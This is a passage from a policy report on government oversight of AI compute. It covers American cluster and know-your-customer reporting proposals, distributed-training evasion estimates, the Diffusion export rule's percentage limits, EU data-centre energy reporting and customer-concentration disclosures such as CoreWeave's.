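Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs, would probably be well above the threshold, and its owner would have had to report acquiring it. But SpaceX acquired nothing when it leased the cluster to Anthropic, and the proposal doesn't say whether a tenant "comes into possession" of a cluster. If a tenant doesn't, control of one of the world's largest clusters could have passed from one leading developer to another without any new report about the cluster.

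BIS might also have learned of the change if Anthropic had planned a training run of more than 10^26 operations there, because Anthropic would have had to report the run and BIS could have asked where it would take place. But a developer that used the cluster to serve customers or to run many smaller experiments would not have had to report either use.

The British return would have the opposite gap, showing Anthropic's share of any capacity SpaceX had in Britain but not whether the chips were in one cluster. An official trying to work out who could train a very large model would want to know both.

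### Training split across small sites

A cluster threshold is based on the assumption that a developer needs a large cluster to train a large model. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tested this assumption with a computer model of training across many small sites.

The study uses the threshold from an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, which would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to register it. The American threshold of 10^20 is about 6,300 times higher. Rahman assumes a well-funded developer that keeps every site below the limit, links its sites only by ordinary internet connections and faces a regulator actively looking for it.

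Rahman concludes that such a developer could still exceed every limit on training compute that governments have proposed or adopted, but that at 10^25 operations, training across small sites would cost about three times as much as training in one place. At 10^26 operations, the hardware alone would cost around $3.8 billion. Few organisations could spend that much without suppliers, banks or employees noticing, and only a developer with a legal reason to split up its chips would have reason to pay extra.

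The estimates for the largest models are also uncertain because they extrapolate from experiments on much smaller models with at most 16 groups of machines, while Rahman's largest scenarios need thousands of groups. Rahman is more confident that split training can get past the limits than about what it would cost.

The study recommends registering clusters by memory as well as speed. Chips of equal speed can differ in memory, as the H100 and H200 do, and memory limits the size of the model a site can hold. Rahman would require registration for any cluster that exceeds the equivalent of 16 H100s in either speed or memory, which is 1,280 gigabytes for memory. An ordinary server with eight chips would fall below this limit. The change would raise the cost of evasion at 10^25 operations by roughly half, so Rahman combines it with chip registries, rewards for whistle-blowers and inspections at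 short notice.

These findings matter less for reporting based on total capacity, because a provider that splits its chips among a hundred sites still reports the same total if it is honest. Splitting them among a hundred companies would hide the total, however, unless the regulator could tell that the companies shared an owner or a customer.

### Checking who the customers are

Commerce had a separate plan for finding out who rented compute. It drew on the banking practice of "know your customer", under which banks must check clients' identities and watch for suspicious behaviour.

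*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed know-your-customer checks for the largest users of AI compute. A provider would use its billing records to add up the operations each customer bought. Before a customer reached a set threshold, the provider would have to verify the company and its ultimate owners, keep records, and tell the government if the customer matched a high-risk description. At the time, a threshold based on the leading models would have covered only a handful of customers.

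Egan and Heim saw an advantage in controlling cloud access as well as chip sales, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't easily recall a chip once it has gone abroad. They also wanted providers to share information with each other, so that a developer could not stay below the threshold by renting from several at once. People had used a similar tactic when American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and Congress eventually made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the reports.

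The government's version was broader in that it covered foreign customers of any size, but narrower in that it left out American customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed on 29 January, would have made American cloud companies verify all their foreign customers unless the companies won an exemption by showing good security practices. They would also have had to make sure that foreign resellers checked their own customers.

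A cloud company would also have to report any deal it knew of with a foreign customer that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that "knowledge" included being aware of a high probability, so a company could not avoid the duty by not asking. Under the order, the report had to name the customer and disclose the training run, but it didn't have to state how much of the provider's capacity the customer used.

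At the time, many providers knew little about their smaller customers. Companies had told BIS in an earlier consultation that there was no standard set of customer information, although they normally asked for an email address and a payment method. Some warned that skilled attackers would get past identity checks.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, supported the aim but not the method. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the checks would be ineffective, create privacy risks for customers and make American cloud companies less competitive.

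Egan and Heim answer some of these objections for their own proposal, but not for the government's version. They argued that the burden would be small because very few customers would be above the threshold, whereas BIS wanted identity checks on every foreign customer. On privacy, they correctly noted that providers already know how much compute each customer uses, but their scheme would also collect the home addresses and dates of birth of a customer's owners, which providers may not have. A return that listed only large corporate recipients would need much less personal information than either scheme.

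### Is computing power the right test?

ITIF's Center for Data Innovation also objected to the quarterly reports. It accepted that the government would benefit from better information about the AI industry, but in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule*, it called computing power a poor measure of a model's risk. It argued that a model trained with a lot of compute might be harmless, while a smaller one might perform better and be more dangerous. It wanted BIS to set thresholds by performance and update them as AI improved.

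The objection is strong against the threshold for training runs. Rahman uses an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations to train when Biden signed the order would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and its developer would no longer have to report it.

Egan and Heim had expected this problem and wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly. The order also required Commerce to update its thresholds, so they were less fixed than the Center for Data Innovation suggested. Updates could account for general progress, but not for a developer whose private methods were much more efficient than everyone else's.

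The other defence of a compute threshold is that a provider can measure compute before and during training without looking at a customer's data. Nobody can test the performance of a model that doesn't exist yet, so a performance threshold would have made the six-month look-ahead much harder to apply.

The objection that computing power is a poor guide to which models are dangerous mostly doesn't apply to reports on clusters or on who holds compute. A cluster can't be tested for dangerous skills, and its computing power is what the government wants to know. Reports on who holds compute might tell officials little about which models are dangerous, but that is a reason to collect other information as well.

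The Center for Data Innovation also worried that open-source projects, in which many people may contribute to a model and nobody clearly owns it, could struggle to answer BIS's questions about who owned and possessed the weights. The 10^26 threshold would have exempted nearly all of these projects at the time, since BIS believed only well-funded technology companies had enough computing power to reach it. The problem would have become more serious if BIS had lowered the threshold to keep up with better training methods.

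### What survived the revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This immediately stopped work on the order's requirements for AI developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025) reports that three days later Trump signed another order telling officials to look for actions taken under Biden's order that might get in the way of the new policy. Officials were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where appropriate, according to Davis Polk's *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development*. BIS never made the quarterly reporting rule final.

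The customer-identification rule's reporting requirement for foreign AI training came from Biden's order, but its identity checks came from an order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term. BIS could therefore have gone ahead with the checks alone. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, and it appears to have gone no further.

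The power to run surveys comes from the Defense Production Act, and an earlier executive order had already delegated it to Commerce, so it did not depend on Biden's order either. As long as that power remains in force, BIS could probably survey companies about their clusters again and this time ask who rents them.

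## The American export rule that set percentages of a provider's capacity

The British return would state each large recipient's share of a provider's total capacity. An American export rule of January 2025 used the same total to limit the share of a company's chips in particular countries. BIS published the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion rule, a week before Biden left office. Companies would have had to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until 19 November 2026. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints customs regulations, still showed the rule's percentages in late August 2026.

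The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exemptions that depended on the destination. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) describes three groups of countries. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, had the easiest access. China and other countries under American arms embargoes, along with Macau, had the most restricted access. All other countries, including India, Brazil and Poland, were in a middle group with limits on how many chips they could get.

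### One authorisation with three limits

A large cloud company could avoid applying for a licence for each shipment by becoming a "universal validated end user". BIS's *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025) describes this status as a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, except in Macau and the embargoed countries. The company had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 allies, own its chips and follow a long list of security rules, including a ban on windows in the core server areas. It also had to tell BIS about a new data centre 180 days before any chips went there.

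The official text, which BIS publishes on its website, sets three limits for these companies:

- at most 25% of their total AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies
- at most 7% in any one country in that outside area
- for American companies, at most 50% outside the United States

The 50% limit would have required an American company to keep at least half its computing power in the United States. A British company would have had to meet the 25% and 7% limits but could have put most of its chips in Norway, for example. The 25% limit would have mattered mainly to companies with sites in several middle-group countries. A company with 7% in each of three such countries would have had only 4% left for all the others.

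### What counted as capacity

BIS measured capacity in total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. Compute Law Blog gives the formula: twice the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number. Specification sheets already count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the TPP of an H100 working on 8-bit numbers is:

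1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

An H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but each number is twice as long, so its TPP is the same. TPP therefore avoids the uncertainty about number formats in BIS's proposed quarterly reports. Like the H100e, it doesn't measure memory.

The total included advanced chips that the company, its subsidiaries and its parent companies owned anywhere in the world. Chips counted towards the owner's total and percentages even if another company used or operated them. If the rule had been in force and SpaceX had held this status, the 325,000 GPUs that Anthropic rents would have counted towards SpaceX's total. A company that operated someone else's chips needed its own authorisation.

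The definition doesn't mention sister companies (other subsidiaries of the same parent), although the part of the rule on chip manufacturing does, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). BIS might have counted a sister company's chips through the parent, but a company could have argued that the omission was deliberate.

### Adding a site in India

Suppose an American provider owns one million H100e, or about 15.8 billion TPP. It has 650,000 in the United States, 200,000 in allied countries and 50,000 in each of India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. It wants to add a site in India.

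If F is its capacity in India and R is its capacity everywhere else, the 7% limit is:

F ÷ (F + R) ≤ 0.07, so F ≤ (0.07 ÷ 0.93) × R

With 950,000 H100e elsewhere, the provider can have at most 71,505 in India, so it can add 21,505. If it moved chips from Texas instead of buying new ones, its total would stay at one million and it could move only 20,000.

| Fleet | Total H100e | In India | India's share | Share in all middle-group countries | Share outside the US |
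|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new site | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 35.0% |
| 21,505 added in India | 1,021,505 | 71,505 | 7.0% | 16.8% | 36.4% |
| 50,000 added in India | 1,050,000 | 100,000 | 9.5% | 19.0% | 38.1% |
| 50,000 added in India and 400,000 in the US | 1,450,000 | 100,000 | 6.9% | 13.8% | 27.6% |

A site of 50,000 H100e in India would break the 7% limit but stay well within the other two. If the provider also added 400,000 at home, the same site would be legal. Every 100,000 H100e added anywhere else would allow about 7,500 more in India.

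Setting limits as percentages of a provider's capacity makes sense if the aim is to keep most computing power in the United States, because a company that wants to expand abroad has to expand at home too. It makes less sense if the worry is theft or misuse of a large cluster in India, because building more capacity in Texas doesn't make the Indian cluster any smaller. A provider with ten million H100e could have put 700,000 of them in one middle-group country.

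The percentages can also rise without any new chips abroad. If the provider stopped at 70,000 of its 1,020,000 H100e in India and then scrapped 200,000 old ones at home, India's share would go from 6.9% to 8.5%. Under the rule, a company can't "transfer or install" more than 7% in one country, and scrapping chips at home does neither. The 50% limit, by contrast, is measured on the dates of the company's half-yearly reports, so an American company could perhaps have gone over 50% in March if it was back under by August.

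### What the companies had to report

Companies with universal status would have had to file two kinds of report every six months. One, due in mid-January and mid-July, would have listed the chips they had received under the authorisation and when. The other, due on 1 February and 1 August, would have listed all the chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries held.

The full account had to include chips that had arrived but were not yet installed, and chips that the company had lost, damaged, moved or resold. An official could therefore add purchases to the previous total, subtract losses and sales, and check whether the result matched the new total. The British bill doesn't require this information, but the Home Secretary could try to add it to the form.

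Read literally, the wording leaves the middle-group countries, the ones the 25% and 7% limits applied to, out of the count of chips installed at each site. This was probably a drafting slip, since the same paragraph requires a breakdown of total computing power that includes those countries.

Neither report required a company with universal status to name its customers. To check a limit by country, BIS needed to know the provider's total and where its chips were, but not who rented them. The rule's method of counting a total could be useful for the British return, but the rule offers no method for calculating a recipient's share.

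BIS did require customers' names from companies with a "national" authorisation, which let a company build data centres in one named country. These companies had to list their current customers in their half-yearly reports, but didn't have to state how much compute each customer used. Foreign companies that couldn't qualify for universal status would therefore have told BIS more about their customers than Microsoft or Google would have.

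The exemption for small orders is a more useful model for a return. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS added up shipments from all sellers and counted them against the buyer's ultimate parent, so a buyer could not have avoided the limit by splitting orders among sellers or subsidiaries. The buyer had to certify that it was below the limit and notify BIS on reaching it. A regulator could use the same approach for a developer that rents from five providers, because only the developer knows its total.

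### Why these percentages, and who objected

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the United States should not "offshore" AI and that the world's AI should run "on American rails". National security adviser Jake Sullivan said in BIS's announcement that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries. BIS also cited the risk that advanced models could help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or conduct mass surveillance.

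These are reasons to keep most capacity in friendly countries, but they don't explain why the limit for one country is 7% rather than 5% or 10%. The 7% limit was probably meant to stop any one country outside the alliance from becoming a major centre for AI. If so, a limit on the number of chips in each country would have been more direct, because several providers could each put 7% of their capacity in the same country.

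Many American technology companies had warned that the rule would disrupt their business, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. American allies and partners also protested. Some had clear reason to, since only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the allied list. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the same group as India.

SemiAnalysis thought the rule arguably made it easier for a few trusted American companies (Microsoft, Google and Amazon) to send chips abroad. Because the limits were percentages of a provider's capacity, a provider with a million H100e could put 70,000 in one middle-group country, while a provider with 20,000 could put only 1,400 there. Buyers without special status had to share a quota for each country of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. One very large provider could therefore have brought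 more chips into a country than all of those buyers together.

The rule offered smaller companies an alternative, the national authorisation, which had a fixed limit equivalent to about 40,000 H100s per company in each country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. A company could use that allowance however small its fleet was at home, but it had to give BIS its customer list and might have had to wait for an agreement between the two governments.

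Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, replied to the broader concern by saying that the rule took account of allies' wish to share in AI's benefits. Countries that gave the United States security assurances could have had their chip quotas doubled, but they would still have needed American permission to get the chips.

### The rule that replaced it

BIS's replacement rule depends on who uses the chips as well as where they are. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in a third country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, restricts such rentals. The rule follows an executive order in using "super intelligence"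 to mean AI in general, so the term covers much more than the superintelligence that the British bill would ban.

Under the new rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of compute to customers that are based in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent company is. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). BIS adds up capacity across data centres that work together as one, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between linked sites.

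BIS's explanation of the rule doesn't settle whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all such customers together, because it uses both "companies" and "an entity". Two unrelated Chinese customers with 500 H100s each would exceed the threshold only if their chips were counted together.

The new control applies to certain customers, so to comply, operators have to find out who directly or indirectly owns their customers and how much compute those customers get. They don't need to know their own total capacity, because the threshold is a fixed amount. The Diffusion rule required a figure for total capacity but no information about customers, while the British return would require both.

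The new rule does include some reporting requirements. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but chips going to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter files reports. Since the duty falls on whoever ships or transfers the chips, the reports probably cover shipments rather than a provider's whole fleet. BIS also kept the Diffusion rule's exemption for chip manufacturing, which requires exporters to record how many chips enter and leave each facility and update the records at least every six months.

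BIS could also learn about a data centre's Chinese customers when its operator applies for a licence. Data centres that already provided such customers with a significant amount of compute have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. This control would not require a provider without customers from the embargoed countries to tell BIS who uses its chips. The details could still change, as BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up capacity across sites.

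## Energy reporting by data centres in Europe and the United States

The European Union has required yearly reports from data centres since 2024. They cover energy and water rather than control of compute, but operators must state each site's capacity in a fixed format by a fixed date, as companies would under the British bill. Unlike the British and American plans for regular reporting, the EU scheme has already collected data, though most data centres seem not to have reported in the first round.

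### What European operators have to report

The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 created the EU's reporting scheme, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) lists what operators must report. The scheme applies to data centres whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined power rating of at least 500 kilowatts. That is enough for about 360 H100s at Colossus 1's 1.4 kilowatts per chip, or about 710 if all the power went to the chips themselves. Data centres that serve only defence or civil protection are exempt.

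The first reports were due on 15 September 2024. Since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May, for the previous calendar year. Operators file a separate report for each site, covering:

- the owner, the operator, the municipality, the type of data centre and its opening date
- the power rating of the installed equipment, and the floor area
- energy and water use, renewable energy and reused heat
- the capacity of the servers and storage
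- data traffic in and out

Server capacity is the closest of these to a measure of compute. Operators add up their servers' scores on a standard performance test, but they only have to include servers installed since the regulation took effect. The consultants who reviewed the first reports for the Commission thought the measure might be too vague and might not capture the performance of servers with GPUs, which are the servers an AI regulator cares about.

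The power rating has a different problem. If it changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. Suppose a site had 20 megawatts of equipment until the end of September and 100 megawatts from October. Weighted by time, the average is:

(20 × 9 + 100 × 3) ÷ 12 = 40 megawatts

The Commission would receive that figure the following May and would not see the full 100 megawatts until the May after that. Operators report server capacity as of 31 December, which is better for detecting growth but would miss equipment installed and removed within the year.

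Only the European Commission and the host country can see an individual data centre's report. The Commission publishes totals and averages for each country and for the EU on an online dashboard. These include total installed power but not server capacity. The directive also requires operators to publish much of the information themselves, except for trade secrets. Since the regulation treats every individual report as commercially sensitive, an operator could argue that the exception covers nearly everything.

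### How many filed, and how accurately

The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), by consultants led by EY, covers the first round of reporting. The consultants had reports from 770 data centres, 35% of the 2,199 they estimated were in the EU. Germany accounted for 335 of the reports. Six countries, including Czechia and Romania, supplied no usable data, and only 18 of Ireland's estimated 123 data centres were included. Some reports were still arriving in June 2025, nine months late.

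The consultants could not calculate a true compliance rate because no country could supply a full count of its data centres, so these figures don't show that 65% of operators broke the rules. The estimate of 2,199 relies heavily on a voluntary online directory and includes sites too small to have to report. The 770 also include small sites, and only 608 were known to be above 500 kilowatts.

A regulator can't pursue operators it doesn't know about, and the Home Secretary would have the same difficulty deciding which companies to designate under the British bill.

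The consultants judged 76.8% of the reporting sites reliable, which is hard to reconcile with their detailed results. They checked four ratios, and only 68.7% of sites passed the check on "full-load hours", the time a site would need to run at full power to use the energy it reported. If a site had to pass all four checks, the overall figure could not be higher than 68.7%. Some sites' figures worked out to more than the 8,760 hours in a year, and others to fewer than 50.

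The averages suggest that some of the worst errors were in the capacity figures. The average site reported 17,075 kilowatts of installed equipment, which used an average of 15,457,020 kilowatt-hours in the year:

15,457,020 ÷ 17,075 ≈ 905 hours

That would mean running at about a tenth of capacity. The medians, 1,287 kilowatts and 5,378,639 kilowatt-hours, give about 4,180 hours at full power, or nearly half of capacity, which is much more believable. A few operators probably entered watts instead of kilowatts. The consultants listed misread units, faulty measurements and typing mistakes as possible causes of the errors.

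One such mistake can badly distort a national total. A two-megawatt site entered in watts rather than kilowatts would appear as two gigawatts, about twice the total that the German average implies for all 335 German sites. In a British return, the same mistake in a provider's total capacity would make every customer's share look a thousand times smaller, so the return would list no customers.

The Commission's software had no automatic checks during the first round. The consultants recommended warning operators when a figure was outside the expected range or didn't fit with their other answers. Such checks would catch most unit errors but would miss wrong figures that were plausible.

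### What operators objected to

In its response to the consultants' second report, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) wanted a careful balance between transparency and business confidentiality. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* also described confidentiality as a notable problem with the reporting rules. The Commission mainly addresses this by keeping individual reports secret and publishing only totals and averages. For averages by type and size of data centre, it also requires data from at least three sites. The regulation has no such minimum for national totals, so a total for Latvia, where one site reported, could reveal that site's capacity.

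Keeping the reports secret also makes them less likely to help someone plan an attack on a data centre. In a March 2026 draft, the European Commission (2026) proposed recording a site's region instead of its municipality, which would make a leaked report slightly less useful to an attacker.

Reporting seems to take a modest amount of time. In a very small survey, about 40% of respondents finished in under two hours and another 40% took more than eight. Even eight hours a year is far less than the 83 hours a quarter implied by BIS's estimate for its AI reports. But 75% of 71 respondents at a workshop found the scheme difficult or fairly difficult, and many users complained of unclear instructions and technical faults.

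The strongest objection came from colocation operators, who rent out space, power and cooling to customers with their own servers. They ran 54% of the sites in the first round. Many could not report on their customers' equipment because they lacked access to the data or their contracts kept it confidential. *Draft delegated act on a Union rating scheme for data centres*, a position paper from the European Data Centre Association (EUDCA), had asked the Commission to take this business model into account.

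The Commission let colocation operators estimate server capacity and collect figures from customers anonymously. Some operators wanted it to drop the questions about customers' equipment. Dropping them would probably make the reports more accurate but would remove the only measure of computing performance.

### The 2026 revision

On 21 September 2026 the European Commission published a revision, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), which would give each data centre a public label. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had two months to scrutinise it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

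Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July draft, describes grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency. The first labels would appear in August 2027. The public would learn something about individual sites for the first time, but the grades don't reveal capacity, because a huge AI cluster and a small company's server room could both get an A.

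The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, criticised an earlier draft of the regulation for ignoring the efficiency of the computing equipment itself (*Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues*, 2026). The Commission might add measures of equipment performance and audits of some reported data after a review due by the end of 2028. Both additions would make the scheme more useful for tracking compute.

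Linklaters expects officials to use the label's ratings in sustainability assessments under the Cloud and AI Development Act, a planned EU law. This would not add information about capacity. The Commission is also considering minimum standards for data centres and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027 (Nordqvist, 2026, *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*).

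### The American bills

Most of the American proposals respond to residents' worries about electricity bills and water. Representative Eugene Vindman introduced the Data Center Oversight Act on 29 October 2026. It would require operators to disclose who owns a data centre, how much energy and water it uses, and any supply costs that other customers might pay (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*). The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, would publish the information. A company that failed to report, or gave incomplete or misleading answers, could be fined up to $1 million a day.

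Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán proposed the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act in June. It would cover AI data centres, or connected groups of them, above 50 megawatts. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that a 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary. The new bill would let the Environmental Protection Agency fine an operator whose report was more than six months late, but it doesn't set the amount of the fine.

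At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 50 megawatts can power about 36,000 H100s. The bill would therefore cover all twenty sites of Company C, the hypothetical firm with 45,000 H100s at each site. Company C would have reported nothing under BIS's proposed threshold for clusters.

Other members of Congress have proposed weaker measures. Representative Hillary Scholten's bill would create a voluntary yearly survey, according to PolicyRisk's *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act*. Europe's experience suggests few companies would answer, since even a mandatory scheme missed most data centres in its first year. *House committee advances data center study bill* (Davidson, 2026) reported in June that a House committee had voted 34–1 for a bill to standardise how the government studies data centres' energy and water use. In early December Representative Debbie Dingell proposed federal permits that would require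 developers to disclose how much power and water a planned site would need, according to *New data center bill would shield households from higher electricity, water bills* (Edwards, 2026).

None of these federal bills has become law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. The EIA may act sooner. It told two senators that it would develop a mandatory national survey of data centres' energy use, according to devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*, which summarises a WIRED report.

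States have also proposed their own rules. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) lists 17 bills from 15 states as of mid-March. California's AB 1577, as introduced, closely resembles the European scheme. It has the same 500-kilowatt threshold and many of the same questions, but it leaves out server capacity and data traffic.

| Scheme | Sites covered | How often | What the public can see |
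|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation of 2024 | 500 kilowatts or more | Yearly | Totals and averages |
| California AB 1577 | 500 kilowatts or more | Monthly | Anonymous, combined figures once a year |
| Colorado SB 26-102 | New demand above 30 megawatts | Yearly | The state's compilation of the reports |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | AI sites above 50 megawatts | Yearly | Reports without confidential commercial information |

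California's monthly reports would be the most useful for detecting change. A site that grew from 20 to 100 megawatts in October would have to report its new capacity within weeks, rather than a year and a half later as in Europe.

### What 100 megawatts can hold

Suppose the owner of a 100-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia A100s, released in 2020, replaces them with B200s, announced in 2024. Nvidia rates the A100 at 400 watts and 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the B200 at 1,000 watts and about 4,500 trillion. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the chips draw half of the site's power, or 50 megawatts.

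| | A100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 50 million watts ÷ 400 = 125,000 | 50 million watts ÷ 1,000 = 50,000 |
| H100e per chip | 624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.315 | 4,500 ÷ 1,979 = 2.274 |
| Total H100e | 39,400 | 113,700 |

The site's computing power would nearly triple while its electrical capacity stayed the same and its number of chips fell by 60%. A regulator who tracked only megawatts would see no change. The regulator also couldn't tell whether the site held any AI chips, since ordinary servers for websites and company databases use electricity too.

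Megawatts are more useful as a check on other figures. A provider that claimed to run 300,000 H100e of these chips on 100 megawatts would have made a mistake or lied, because that is not enough power. An inspector could check the claim against the electricity meter without seeing any customer's data. For this to work, the return would have to state which chips and how much power each site had.

### The building and the tenant

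Energy reports cover buildings because buildings have meters and need planning permission. But there may be several companies between the one that runs a building and the people who use its chips. For example, a property company might rent space to a neocloud that supplies an AI developer through Microsoft. The European report would name only the property company, even if the developer used every chip in the building.

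The European regulation defines two kinds of customer, those who bring their own servers and those who use the operator's, but it has no field for their names. The report can therefore stay almost the same when the customer changes. If Colossus 1 had been in France when SpaceX leased it to Anthropic, its owner, operator, location and power rating would have stayed the same. Its energy use might have changed, but it might also have changed if SpaceX had trained a larger model.

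The American ownership rules would not reliably show who controls the chips in a data centre. Vindman's bill would tell residents who owns the data centre, which would help them work out whom to hold responsible for noise or higher bills, but the owner could be an investor with no say over how the chips are used.

Colocation operators know which companies rent their space and how much power each contract provides, even if they know nothing about the servers. They could therefore report each large tenant and its megawatts fairly easily. In the example, this would reveal the neocloud but not Microsoft or the developer.

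## Company accounts that disclose customers above ten per cent

American accounting rules already require listed companies to disclose how much of their revenue comes from each large customer. Energy reports for data centres don't include this information. Revenue is an imperfect guide to compute, but companies have published these percentages for years, and some of those companies rent out AI chips.

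### The 10% rule

ASC 280, the American accounting standard on how companies report the separate parts of their business, requires a company to disclose when a single customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue. The company must also state the amount and which part of the business earned it. According to Fatskills, a revision site for accountancy exams, companies under common control count as a single customer. A developer that bought through four subsidiaries, each supplying 6% of a provider's revenue, would therefore appear as one customer supplying 24%. The British draft has no rule for grouping customers in this way.

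Common control is a fairly narrow test for grouping customers. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI but doesn't control it, so a provider that sells to both counts them as two customers. Bank regulators group borrowers that depend on each other financially, as well as those under common control.

The standard doesn't require a company to name the customer. Until 2020, a separate rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, required the company to do so if losing the customer would seriously harm its business. The SEC replaced that rule with a more general duty to describe any important dependence on customers, which leaves companies more discretion.

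Akamah's *Strategic Non-disclosure of Major Customer Identity* found that companies were more likely to withhold major customers' names in industries with more private firms. This may be because private rivals could use a listed company's customer list without having to publish their own. Reporting the names confidentially to a regulator would largely avoid this problem.

It is unclear why the standard-setters chose 10% for the customer rule. According to an excerpt published by PwC, the same standard uses 10% of revenue, profit or assets to decide which parts of a business a company must report separately. The customer rule may just follow that convention. The threshold is meant to help investors see how badly a company would suffer if a customer left, so a regulator cannot use it to judge how much compute is dangerous.

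### CoreWeave's large customers

CoreWeave is a neocloud that went public in March 2025. The annual figures below come from its prospectus (CoreWeave, 2025) and from *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, a collection of extracts from its later reports. The 2026 figures come from *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026).

| Period | Large customers' shares of revenue | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
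| 2022 | Largest 16%, next two not given separately | 41% |
| 2023 | Microsoft 35%, two others 21% and 17% | 73% |
| 2024 | Microsoft 62%, one other 15% | 77% |
| 2025 | Microsoft 67% | 67% |
| April–June 2026 | 36%, 26% and 10% | 72% |
| July–September 2026 | 30% and 24% | 54% |

Microsoft is the only customer that CoreWeave names alongside a percentage. CoreWeave identifies the others by letter and warns that the same letter may refer to different customers in different reports. The accounts also don't show whether Microsoft used the capacity itself or rented it out to a developer.

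OpenAI and Meta appear by name elsewhere in the reports because their contracts are so large. By the end of September 2025, OpenAI had committed to pay CoreWeave up to $22.4 billion over several years and Meta up to $14.2 billion, according to a company announcement on Business Wire. Neither reached 10% of CoreWeave's revenue that year because most of the capacity was not yet running. CoreWeave hasn't named its new large customers of 2026, but OpenAI and Meta are the obvious candidates.

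In CoreWeave's latest table, "Customer A" falls from 67% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 24% a year later. Sean declines to treat the two figures as the same company because of the warning about letters. Converting the percentages into dollars suggests that they probably are:

- July–September 2025: 67% of $1,365 million ≈ $915 million
- July–September 2026: 24% of $3,661 million ≈ $879 million

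The 2025 customer must be Microsoft, since $915 million is about 18% of CoreWeave's full-year revenue and no other customer reached 10%. If Customer A is still Microsoft, it paid almost as much as before, but its share fell by nearly two-thirds because CoreWeave's revenue almost tripled. An official who saw only the percentages might conclude that Microsoft had given up most of its chips.

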